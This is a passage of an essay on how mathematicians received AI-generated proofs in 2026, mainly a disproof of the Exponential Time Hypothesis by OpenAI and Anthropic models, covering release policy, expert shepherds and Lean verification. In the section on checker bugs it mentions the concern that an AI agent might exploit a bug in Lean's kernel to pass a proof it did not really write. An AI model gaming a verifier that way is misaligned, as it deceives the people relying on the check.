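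Duminil-Copin also feared that young scholars would be discouraged. Bradford wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for young people to establish themselves, which depends partly on jobs and grants. If committees keep rewarding people mainly for solving known problems, they will be rewarding work that a company's model can also do.

Others were sorry to lose the pleasure of the work. Nicholas Williams accepted that mathematics had gained many new facts and pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures should be. Still, he felt that the era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart was ending, and "this feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Neither a better release policy from OpenAI nor free access to the models would help with that.

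Wilton was angrier with OpenAI than the others were. He accused the company of being happy to do away with the community's structures for financial gain. He argued that it implied mathematics is no longer a human activity by naming no authors, and made the results impossible for the community to digest by avoiding journals. He added that its models had learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made available for free.

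Wilton also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how often its model failed. He was wrong about the overall rate, which Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) had already mentioned on 7 October. Contributors wrote their pieces for the collection within days, so a few such errors are to be expected, and this one does not weaken his other objections.

Gasarch considered longer-term dependence on AI in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), posted on 18 October. He imagines that within ten years AI has proved everything that known techniques can prove, so mathematics needs new ideas. People might supply them, and he hopes they will have kept trying, but AI might have spoiled them so much that they no longer can. He compares this to himself and Fortnow having to live as hunter-gatherers, and expects that wild animals would eat them both.

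Later AI systems might come up with the new ideas instead. But Gasarch thinks the companies might also lose interest, since mathematicians with open problems are not a big market. If the field had come to rely on the companies' models, it would then be left without the models or the skills. Chess gives him some optimism about access. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, nobody could buy a program that strong for use at home, but now anyone can download a free one that beats the world champion. He leaves open whether theorem provers will become as easy to get.

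### What they welcomed, and what left them unmoved

Gasarch was also pleased, telling his mother that AI had solved some problems he cared about. A week earlier, in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026), he had discussed several of the new results and noted how much each surprised him.

Gasarch was most impressed by the proof of a conjecture of Erdős and Turán about arithmetic progressions, which are sequences with equal steps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. The conjecture is that if the sum of the reciprocals of an infinite set of positive whole numbers, $1/a_1 + 1/a_2 + \dots$, grows without limit, then the set contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for progressions of three terms in 2020. Gasarch had thought that people might prove it for four terms, but that longer progressions were out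 of reach. OpenAI's model proved it for every length, and he now hopes the proof will soon be "people-understood".

Another result changed Gasarch's view of how the model works. It concerns the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five with a network of 1,581 points that needs at least five colours. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had raised the limit to six, he assumed that the model had searched cleverly for a larger network.

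It had instead shown that any five-colour painting of the plane would lead to another with a certain regularity, and then that no such regular painting exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings before, but nobody had used them to draw a conclusion about all colourings. Gasarch saw this as a clear case in which searching had reached its limits and the model found a new approach. The proof also bears on his fear about the next ten years, because if a new use of an old idea can get this far, known techniques may take longer to run out than people expect.

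On the first morning, Fortnow wrote enthusiastically that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades combined. He added this to the top of a post he had written the week before, in what he now called "a quaint and quiet time". The older part described how researchers, some with the help of AI, were answering open questions he had posed. One question came from page 40 of his doctoral thesis, and he didn't seem to mind that someone else had answered it.

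In Proofs and Prompts, Tim Santens singled out a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis that he had thought of as "complete science fiction". He concluded that mathematics as a research discipline would have to change massively. Seven weeks later, Anthropic had already proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a much stronger statement.

Agence Science-Presse's *IA* (2026) described a profession divided over whether the papers were the start of a revolution or the mathematical equivalent of AI "slop". In a comment on Aaronson's blog that Gasarch quotes, an algebraic geometer named Tristan suggested that if an "autocomplete" could produce a theorem so readily, perhaps the work had never been very demanding. He added that algebraic geometry mercifully still required genuine creativity. Wu had noticed colleagues arguing that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important, and remarked,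 "I had already passed that stage." Tristan could still turn out to be right about algebraic geometry, but someone who lowers their opinion of a problem only after a machine has solved it is not giving independent evidence that the problem was easy.

Fortnow had better reasons to be calm about the badly written papers. On Computational Complexity, he recalled that he had given up on fully understanding some famous results by human authors. One was the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by reading only small parts of them, even though he had heard its authors speak about it. Sometimes, he wrote, one has to trust a paper's authors and the people who have read it closely. That doesn't fully apply to OpenAI's papers, because they were written by a model, which couldn't be invited to give a talk about them.

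Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two problems deeply creative and said he was stunned. In Proofs and Prompts, he reports that the problems "could not be farther apart", yet the solutions used one of his regular techniques and two related papers. The technique replaces a manifold, a curved space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in the second paper.

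Sauer warns against looking for the part of mathematics that machines cannot do, as Nicholas Williams did when he pointed to understanding and the choice of conjectures. He argues that if mathematicians retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities, their role will keep shrinking as the models improve. He says they should instead radically expand their idea of what a mathematician is and does, though two days after the release he had not yet said what that larger role would be.

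## How did OpenAI and Anthropic propose to share the work with academics?

In its announcement of 26 October, OpenAI called its manuscript disproving ETH, along with those for two other results, "raw research data", and said it planned to turn the data into scientific understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to study the results and advise on how to release them. Anthropic simply posted a paper and a Lean proof for anyone to read.

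Both models had found their algorithms on 16 October, so for ten days each company knew that ETH was false while most people who relied on it did not. OpenAI used some of that time to bring in a few specialists. That gave academics a say they had not had on 6 October, but a company decided which of them heard first.

### What "raw data" means here

Mathematicians had complained all month about papers that were painful to read and that nobody understood. Calling a manuscript "data" concedes this, since nobody expects data to be well written or to come with an author who can defend every step. The term also fairly describes a correct proof that no person has yet understood, but using it leaves most of the remaining work to others.

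The comparison with data is imperfect. A laboratory that publishes measurements normally describes its instrument well enough for another laboratory to repeat them. Outsiders could study OpenAI's proof but could not run the internal model that produced it.

The ETH manuscript was also less raw than the label suggests. According to Novaknown, which relays reporting by the journal *Science*, the first version was "completely unreadable" and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Almost exactly ten days passed between the discovery and the release. OpenAI had therefore done, or at least arranged, much of the work of making the manuscript readable before releasing it.

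It could perhaps have done the same for the papers of 6 October. Gasarch noted that Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version of the unique games proof and got one, and he wondered why OpenAI had not done that itself. Fortnow's experience suggests that a company can sometimes make a proof more readable with almost no effort, though the ten-day rewrite suggests that this is not always possible. The company is better placed than a volunteer to make the first attempt, since it has the model, the prompts and the money.

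### Three results and three ways to release them

The shepherds advised a different release strategy for each of the three results, which came from separate fields.

The mathematical result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Mathematicians have known for about a century that such a set in the plane can have zero area. The Kakeya conjecture is that the set must still have the same dimension as the space it lies in, so it cannot be as thin as a curve.

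The local smoothing conjecture states that although a wave can focus sharply at a single moment, averaging over a short time removes a definite amount of that sharpness. Mathematicians connect this to the Kakeya problem by breaking a wave into thin beams that travel in different directions. The wave is strongest where many beams overlap, and making beams in every direction overlap as much as possible produces a Kakeya set. A limit on how strongly waves can focus therefore also limits how small a Kakeya set can be.

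Pearl reports that OpenAI said its mathematical results had been formalized in Lean. That gave specialists a reason to spend time on the local smoothing proof before anyone had explained it to them. It also made choosing the first readers more delicate, because local smoothing implies several other well-known conjectures about waves and Fourier analysis, and many people outside any one group would have wanted to see the argument early.

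OpenAI published the ETH manuscript and a Lean proof on its GitHub account, and three complexity theorists opened a public examination the same day. This was the most open way to proceed. It suited the result because researchers in many areas had assumed ETH, and anyone about to publish another conditional lower bound needed to know that it was false.

The physics result concerned quantum field theories, which describe particles and forces. Physicists have used one of them, quantum chromodynamics, for about 50 years to calculate how quarks bind together. It works extremely well, but nobody had proved that it exists mathematically, as a single consistent object in four dimensions and not just a successful set of approximations. OpenAI announced a proof that it does, and another for a unified completion of the Standard Model, a larger theory that contains the known particles and still makes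 sense at arbitrarily short distances.

In this case the physics group decided to write up the result itself and, in OpenAI's words quoted by Pearl, "to hold off on releasing the AI-produced artifacts." So physicists outside the group learned that a model had solved the problem, but not how it had done so.

There is a good case for waiting. If the people who write the paper have worked through the argument, they can answer questions and correct mistakes, which is what the advisory group AGMAI had asked for in September. Waiting may also spare other physicists from each struggling through the same bad draft. And specialists made the decision, persuading a company to hold back something it could have published that day.

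Everyone else in the field is worse off. A doctoral student who has spent three years trying to construct such a theory now has reason to stop, but can't read the proof, build on it or look for an error in it. Mathematicians were in much the same position in September, when they heard that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but not which ones. The physicists at least know which problem it is, which may be enough for some of them to find their own proof, as Xiao Ma did with the unit distance conjecture after being told the answer.

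The group could also lose its lead while it holds the result back to understand it. Two companies' models found an algorithm for 3-SAT on the same day, and another company could publish its own construction of quantum chromodynamics before the physicists finish writing.

### How the ETH group came together

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to Novaknown, *Science* reported that the three signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment.

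Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams were well suited to the job. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis and studied it for 27 years, and Williams had shown that SETH implies the lower bound for the orthogonal vectors problem. All three had built on the assumption that the model refuted, so they had good reason to look hard for a mistake. Fortnow called them "three of my favorite complexity theorists" on the blog Computational Complexity.

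They wrote an open letter to their colleagues, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* (TCS stands for theoretical computer science). In it, they explained that OpenAI had told them of "a claimed refutation" and planned to release the documents, and that their names might appear in connection with the release. They wanted to give their own perspective and invite others to take part.

The wording is cautious, and the three began with a disclaimer that by taking part they were not vouching for the result. The disclaimer was justified, because OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October, one day before publication, so they must have had very little time with the finished text.

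This was a change from May, when nine mathematicians verified the unit distance proof before OpenAI released it and published their remarks alongside it. In October, OpenAI announced the experts' names first, with their assessment to follow. A complexity theorist would understand the difference from the disclaimer, but a journalist or an investor might notice only that the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis were working with the company that had refuted it. OpenAI benefits from that impression whatever the three experts write.

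Because the three had not signed a confidentiality agreement, they could talk to colleagues before the release and criticise the manuscript or the company afterwards without asking OpenAI's permission. If they had signed one, readers would have had less reason to trust their disclaimer, because they could not have known what the agreement had kept the three from adding.

The lack of payment is harder to judge. It protects the three academics from the suspicion that OpenAI bought their support. But AGMAI had wanted companies to pay for such study without directing it, and unpaid work meets only the second condition. The universities that employ the three mostly pay for their time. The few hundred dollars that each result of 6 October cost OpenAI would buy very little of a professor's time. A company that gets that time free has no financial reason to slow down.

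### Work that nobody asked for

On 7 October, the day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". The complaint is also relevant to the shepherd plan, under which academics are asked to work on results that a company has chosen.

Aaronson reports that people widely mocked the sentence on social media. He imagines the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. Ramanujan was an unknown clerk in Madras when he sent Hardy pages of unsolicited theorems in 1913. Mathematics would have lost a great deal if Hardy had thrown them away.

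That seems a decisive answer to the sentence itself. Mathematicians have never needed permission to prove things, and by publishing ETH as a conjecture they had invited others to settle it. But the comparison leaves out that Hardy then brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, questioned him about his methods and worked with him for years. Hardy also had only one such correspondent, while OpenAI had released results on 372 problems in a day.

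A better version of the complaint is about who sets the agenda. Academics are formally free to ignore a company's manuscript, and nobody forced Williams, Impagliazzo or Paturi to take part, but researchers can hardly ignore the news that one of their field's main assumptions is false. The specialists who study the proof have to put off whatever they had planned for that autumn, and they had no influence over the timing or over which problem the model worked on. The shepherds could advise OpenAI only on what to do with results it already had.

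Aaronson also gives a reason to do the work. He thinks that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers of 6 October, they could use them for all sorts of new things, some of practical value. On that view, they would be doing the work more for their field than for OpenAI. This is probably the best argument for the shepherds' task, though it applies equally to a proof released without shepherds.

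### What Anthropic did instead

*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* appeared on the repository Hexagon with Anthropic as its contributor. Novaknown reports that the company appointed no outside reviewers. Anthropic put the Lean files on its GitHub account.

The posting is labelled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", so readers know before opening the file that nobody at Anthropic claims to understand all of it. The licence lets anyone copy, adapt and republish the paper, even commercially, if they credit the source. Readers can also download the source files and rewrite the exposition without retyping the formulas.

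Anthropic's provenance statement doesn't explain why the company released the paper without outside readers. It does mention that a model at OpenAI had obtained a similar result, so Anthropic knew about that result by then. Once OpenAI had published, waiting for a group of experts would have gained Anthropic little and made its own discovery look secondary. That may fully explain the decision, although Anthropic also had ten days to look for reviewers, as OpenAI did.

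In one respect Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to what AGMAI had asked for, because it put its paper in a scholarly repository while OpenAI was still using its own GitHub account. Anthropic also treated all outsiders alike by giving none of them a head start. But this meant that nobody outside the company could object to the draft, suggest a different form of release or warn colleagues that the news was coming.

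The labels also show that Anthropic's researchers could not take full responsibility for the argument, as AGMAI expects authors to. OpenAI's plan at least names people whose task is to understand the argument, while Anthropic left that to whoever was interested.

The result was famous enough that publishing the proof attracted many expert readers, most of whom neither company had chosen. Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and Computational Complexity recommended starting with O'Donnell's. Neither O'Donnell nor Kintali was a shepherd, and nor was Szeider, who worked out one day after the release when OpenAI's algorithm falls back on exhaustive search.

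The shepherds gave volunteers a place to put their findings together, which volunteers otherwise lack. According to Novaknown, the shepherds' discussion site also carries reports on checks of Anthropic's Lean proof, so Anthropic got some of the benefit of an organised examination that it did nothing to arrange. It is also difficult to say which company's approach worked better, because the same people were reading both proofs at the same time.

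### Who should choose the first readers?

In a passage that Pearl quotes, OpenAI concedes the main objection to its plan, which is that choosing the first shepherds "necessarily shapes who gets involved first and creates asymmetry of information". Someone who learns early that ETH is false can drop a project that can no longer succeed, start looking for consequences of the new algorithm and have a paper ready on the day everyone else hears the news.

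There is little sign that this happened with ETH. The head start lasted ten days at most, and the first simplifications and the first new theorem came from people outside the group. In physics the advantage could last much longer, because it continues until the group finishes its paper.

Pearl worries about where such a system might lead. He jokes that, "taken to extremes", it would resemble the way Immortan Joe, the warlord in *Mad Max: Fury Road*, controls the water and releases it to a thirsty crowd when he chooses. The problem arises because OpenAI has the only supply. Specialists who hope to be chosen next time therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody pays them or asks them to keep quiet.

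One remedy is to let academics choose who examines a result. An open call wouldn't work, because asking complexity theorists who would like to examine a disproof of ETH amounts to announcing one. Either the company tells everyone at once, as Anthropic did, or someone picks a few people in private. AGMAI or a professional society could do this instead of the company, by keeping a list of willing specialists in each field, including younger ones, and supplying names when a company asks.

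Astronomers have long dealt with a similar problem in sharing the Hubble Space Telescope. Committees of astronomers decide who gets time on it, and a successful team usually has some months alone with its data before the data become public. Astronomers accept this head start because their peers award it and it ends on a known date. OpenAI's plan would be much easier to defend if it had both features.

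The plan would still be hard to extend to a release like that of 6 October. If each of those 372 problems had needed three shepherds, OpenAI would have had to fill more than 1,100 places, and would have had to ask many of the same experts several times. The plan suits a few famous results, which attract readers anyway. Three leading specialists are less likely to shepherd an obscure theorem unpaid, even though such a theorem is more likely to need someone to organise its study.

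OpenAI gave researchers another way to take part on 15 November. *Our new blog for science* offers them a place to publish findings made with AI, explain how they checked the work and where a method fell short, and discuss open questions about scientific practice. That could be useful to people who already work with the models. But OpenAI decides what appears on the blog, so an academic who wants to criticise the shepherd plan would do better to write elsewhere.

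## What can a proof checker settle, and what must people check?

According to Novaknown, both companies told the journal *Science* that Lean had formally verified their results. Lean had verified the theorems in the companies' files, which was enough to disprove ETH, but these differed slightly from the theorems in the papers. OpenAI's file gives a slower running time than its paper. Both files also count an algorithm's steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give times for a model of an ordinary computer. Volunteers dealt with most of these differences in under two weeks, well before the three shepherds had reached any verdict.

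### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file for a result like this one contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. The definitions fix what a 3-SAT puzzle is, what counts as an algorithm and how to measure its running time. The formal statement uses them to express the theorem. Lean's checking program, the kernel, tests every step of the proof by the same rules, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

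But the kernel has no access to the paper, so if the author puts the wrong theorem into the file, a correct proof of it will pass. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but state that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

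That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement, and the author would soon find out why. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the checker accepts the proof and nothing draws attention to the error.

With ETH, such a mistake would be easy to make. Suppose a formal statement measured the size of a 3-SAT puzzle by its length in bits instead of its number of variables. Each of n variables needs its own name, and most of those names take about log n bits, so the whole puzzle takes at least about $n \log n$ bits. A puzzle that is L bits long therefore has at most about $L/\log L$ variables, and trying every setting of them would take roughly $2^{L/\log L}$ steps. Since $L/\log L$ is a vanishing fraction of L, this exhaustive search would count as a subexponential algorithm. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be something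 that every complexity theorist already knew.

OpenAI's formal statement avoids this problem, though someone had to read the file to find that out. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the exponent depends on n, and the length of the input affects the running time only through a polynomial factor.

### Could the checker itself be wrong?

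Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend also running an important proof through several other checkers. Two separately written programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that this approach worked well for many years. But in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and for a short time people found many more in Lean's kernel and the other checkers.

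Some people also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. He built a new, formally verified checker, which Lean users used in November to check Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Volunteers have replayed both ETH proofs under independent checkers, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*. A false theorem could pass only if all of those checkers had bugs that the same proof triggered, which is possible but far less likely than an ordinary error in a long paper.

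A Lean file can also leave out part of a proof. An author can temporarily skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

The Xena Project recommends asking four questions about any Lean file: whether the formal statement matches the paper, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. A computer can answer all but the first. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the website Artificial Wasteland applied these questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, and two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. The most common problem was one the kernels could not catch: 13 statements on the website's pages claimed more than the files proved. These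 numbers may not carry over to other people's files, because this was one small website auditing itself.

OpenAI's release of 6 October had the same problem on a larger scale. The Xena Project counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the corollary is an achievement in itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have concluded that a machine had checked the proof of the conjecture.

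None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had any Lean code, but this is only weak evidence for Lean. More than half of the papers in the release had no Lean code, and all three withdrawals were due to a sign error, so they may amount to a single mistake. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign if the sign matters to the argument.

### The faster running time in OpenAI's paper

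OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of about $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. In the theorem that Lean checked, the exponent is about $n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$. The extra factor of log log n makes the checked bound slower. As in the earlier table, what matters is the exponent as a share of n. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constants ignored, the shares are:

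| log n | log log n | √(log n) | Share in the paper | Share in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 16 | 256 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| $2^{20}$ | 20 | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| $2^{30}$ | 30 | 32,768 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| $2^{40}$ | 40 | 1,048,576 | 0.00004 | 0.0015 |

The first row describes a puzzle with $2^{65,536}$ variables, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. At that size, the paper's bound is far better than exhaustive search, while the checked bound only matches exhaustive search. The checked bound falls more slowly, but it still falls because repeatedly doubling the denominator outweighs squaring the numerator. Both shares tend to zero, so either bound disproves ETH.

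OpenAI disclosed in the note accompanying its Lean files that the manuscript has the sharper bound, and two days after the release Fortnow described the Lean proof as "slightly weaker" on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI was less careful with *Science*, because Lean had not verified the running time in the title result of its paper.

According to Novaknown, Anthropic's file proves the main theorem of Anthropic's paper, which gives the sharper exponent for 3-SAT. A machine has therefore checked that some algorithm for 3-SAT is that fast. It has not checked OpenAI's claim that its algorithm reaches the same speed for conditions of any fixed length. Anyone who uses that stronger result has to rely on the written proof.

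### What counts as one step?

A running time is a number of steps, and what counts as a step depends on the machine. Theorists often use a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves along it one cell at a time. An ordinary computer can jump straight to any place in its memory, so theorists model it as a random-access machine.

Moving between the standard models of computation makes little difference to ETH. A Turing machine can imitate T steps of a random-access machine in a number of steps that is a fixed power of T, such as $T^2$ or $T^3$. If T is $2^{0.02n}$, then $T^3$ is $2^{0.06n}$. An exponent that is a vanishing fraction of n remains one after tripling. The slowdown is even smaller when a random-access machine imitates a Turing machine.

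The choice of machine matters because each company had used its own model of computation, and a small oversight in such a model can make it unrealistically powerful. One example is a computer that can add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in a single step. Squaring a number doubles its number of digits, so after n squarings the computer holds a number with about $2^n$ digits. That is enough for one digit for each setting of n variables, and every further operation then works on all the settings at once. Theorists have known since the 1970s that such a machine could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. A correct proof that 3-SAT is easy on that machine would have no bearing on ETH.

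On 26 October, the day OpenAI released its paper, Carlos Toledo, who replicates such proofs independently, pointed out that the step from the companies' machine models to the usual one was informal. Alkan reports that outside researchers proved that step in Lean between 2 and 5 November. On 6 November, Toledo described checks for both companies' proofs on ethdiscussion.blog, the site that hosts the open examination. According to Novaknown, he also supplied a machine-checked running time for the model of an ordinary computer.

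It is fair to say that Toledo closed the gap, with some qualifications that he published himself. A few of the connecting steps are in prose, not in Lean. The proofs he checked are modified copies of the companies' files, so anyone relying on them must check that the changes did not alter a definition. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs, and another agent approved part of the work. Toledo notes that this agent's approval "is not human approval".

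Claude wrote proofs for Toledo. This matters little for the proofs in Lean, because the kernel would reject a bad proof from any author. It matters more for the steps in prose, where the reader has to rely on the model. Those steps are probably sound, since they connect well-understood machines and ETH could still hold only if they added an enormous amount of running time. Writing them in Lean would still be worthwhile and would need no new ideas.

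Toledo's last qualification is that the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the one in textbooks "remains a reading, not a theorem". More Lean code cannot settle whether the two match, because someone would have to read the definitions in that code too.

### Who has read the formal statements?

Totó Busnello reported on the discussion site that he had read both companies' formal statements by hand. He did not compare them with the companies' papers, so he can vouch for what he found in the files but not that the papers contain the same theorems.

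Novaknown doesn't name anyone who compared OpenAI's Lean statement with its paper. But Szeider, who calculated when OpenAI's algorithm falls back on exhaustive search, also checked the Lean statement. On 27 October he judged that it correctly states the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not assess the proof, which the kernel had already checked. Together, the two checks provide what a disproof of ETH needs, which is a valid proof and a specialist's confirmation that it proves the right result.

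He was only one reader, and he had the file for at most a day. A second specialist would strengthen the case. Still, this assurance is more precise than what most theorems get, because a journal referee has to judge a statement and a long proof together.

Anthropic's file has had less human attention. According to its paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. An appendix says that no person was known to have checked the proof at the time of writing. Busnello has since read the formal statement, but nobody has publicly compared that statement with the paper.

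A language model makes many careless mistakes that it would not repeat on a second reading, and a fresh instance of the same model can catch those. But if the model misunderstood a definition while writing the file, another instance with the same training may well misunderstand it in the same way, and asking ten instances would not help much. A model from another company would be a better reviewer, and a complexity theorist would be better still.

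Such a mistake in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's formal statement would do limited damage, because the other company's would still disprove ETH. The two companies' models wrote these files separately, so the disproof would fail only if each file contained its own mistake that made the theorem too easy to prove. But Anthropic's claim to have disproved ETH depends on its own file, which the company could have asked a specialist to read before publishing.

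Checking the statement file would not have taken long, because Anthropic kept it short for that purpose. Statements in other fields can be much harder to check. A Xena Project post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has had its AI system prove in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

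The post argues that the best evidence for that statement is the proof itself. This is a good argument for the classification, because if Axiom's system had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. The argument does not carry over to ETH, because a disproof only has to show that one fast algorithm exists, and a mistake in the definitions that undercounts the algorithm's steps makes that easier to prove. For ETH, the existence of a proof is therefore little evidence that the definitions are right, so people have to read them.

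Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, with no paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They could do this although nobody had understood the proof, which is millions of lines long. The statement, which people must check, is about twenty lines long. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* says that the line about the Riemann hypothesis itself uses the library's definition of the zeta function, which other people had already checked closely.

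For ETH, the companies had supplied their own machine models, which nobody had checked beforehand. If the Lean community had already agreed on a standard definition of running time, readers could have accepted the disproof about as quickly as they accepted the Riemann hypothesis. Writing such a definition is unglamorous work for complexity theorists and Lean experts, but they would have to do it only once, and every later result about the speed of algorithms would benefit.

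Google DeepMind itself warns that people must still check whether each formal statement in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-written formalizations, matches the paper it formalizes.

### The proof on paper

Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a Lean proof of it doesn't establish that the paper's argument is correct. A model that writes the Lean proof can take a different route from the printed one or silently fix a mistake in it. Lean would then have verified that the theorem is true, but the printed proof could still be wrong.

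*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) is mainly about the difference between finding any proof of a given statement that Lean accepts and faithfully translating a whole text, including its definitions and arguments. An AI system can find such a proof without translating anything. The paper argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which readers had already criticised in September, does not correspond to the written proof.

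They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous. They rank the task above the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve in general. The result covers every text that anyone could write, including very strange ones, so a specialist can still compare a short theorem about 3-SAT with a short Lean statement, as Szeider did. But it suggests that no company will ever have a tool that makes such comparisons unnecessary.

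Anthropic's paper also acknowledges this problem: AI models compared the Lean file with the printed argument, which was "not a mechanical check". This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether ETH is false, but a researcher who wants to use a lemma from the middle of the paper elsewhere can't ignore it, because the lemma may not appear in the Lean file in the same form. That researcher has to find the lemma in the Lean file or read its printed proof as carefully as any other.

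### The open examination

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams used the *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* to invite colleagues to join their examination, and volunteers such as Toledo and Busnello reported their checks on its site. The three declined at the outset to certify the result and had still not certified it a month later.

Novaknown reports that by 28 November they had published no findings and had set no date for doing so. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking other researchers what form it should take. According to *Science*, a conference could follow, possibly in person in 2027.

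Impagliazzo had told *Science* that, for him, the result was "not 100% certain". Holger Dell of the IT University of Copenhagen, who was not involved, told the journal that it was clearly a major breakthrough. These remarks are compatible, since Impagliazzo had agreed to examine the proof and had good reason not to announce a conclusion before doing so.

Alkan reports that, as of 7 November, the three still had to settle whether the Lean files define ETH as textbooks do, and to check OpenAI's sharper bound. The second job is much larger. Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended theorem in a day, but checking the sharper bound means following a long argument written by a machine. If the three publish everything together, they will have to hold back their answer about the definition until they have checked the bound.

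They could instead begin with a signed page on the definitions alone, stating which files they had read, which version of ETH they had compared them with, and whether the two agree. They would not have to claim that they understood the proof, and the page would answer the one question that Toledo's checks could not. The longer examination could then proceed as their other work allows.

The kernels have checked the proofs in the Lean files. The examiners have not yet given a verdict, but that doesn't count against those checks. Novaknown writes that no person has confirmed either proof. This is true if confirming a proof means reading and endorsing all of it, but it makes the disproof sound less certain than it is.

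### The error in Babai's proof

Taking time over a result like this has a well-known precedent. In November 2015 László Babai of the University of Chicago announced a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. Theorists considered it one of the biggest results in years and many studied it, but a serious error went unnoticed for fourteen months, until Harald Helfgott found it.

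The error was in Babai's analysis of the running time. His algorithm still gave the right answers, but one part could take longer than he had thought, so he replaced his original bound with a weaker one. Within about a week he had repaired the algorithm and restored the original bound.

The disproof of ETH is also a claim about running time, so it could contain the same kind of mistake. If one step of the algorithm took much longer than believed, the total time might no longer be subexponential, and the hypothesis would not be disproved. Babai was a leading expert who could answer questions about his own proof, yet he and his readers missed the mistake for more than a year. A month is therefore not long to check a paper that a machine wrote.

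But nobody had checked Babai's proof by machine. To formalize it, someone would have had to derive the running time of every part, and the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Both ETH files include the running time in the theorem itself, so Lean's check rules out an error like Babai's unless the definition of running time is wrong. People can check that by reading a few definitions rather than studying a proof for a year.

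Babai's precedent applies much better to the parts that Lean hasn't checked. OpenAI's sharper bound, like Babai's, is a claim about running time that rests on a long written argument, and an error in that argument could go unnoticed for months. If someone found an error that nobody could repair, OpenAI would have to fall back on the bound in its Lean file. The result would lose a factor of log log n, but ETH would still be false.

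A specialist can also now read and check the whole of the 18-page version by Mazor and Pass, which Cook describes as a simpler refutation. When many people can follow an argument, someone is more likely to find any error in it, as Helfgott did with Babai's paper. He found the error while preparing to explain the paper to other mathematicians at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, not as a referee.

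## Who turns a correct proof into one that people understand?

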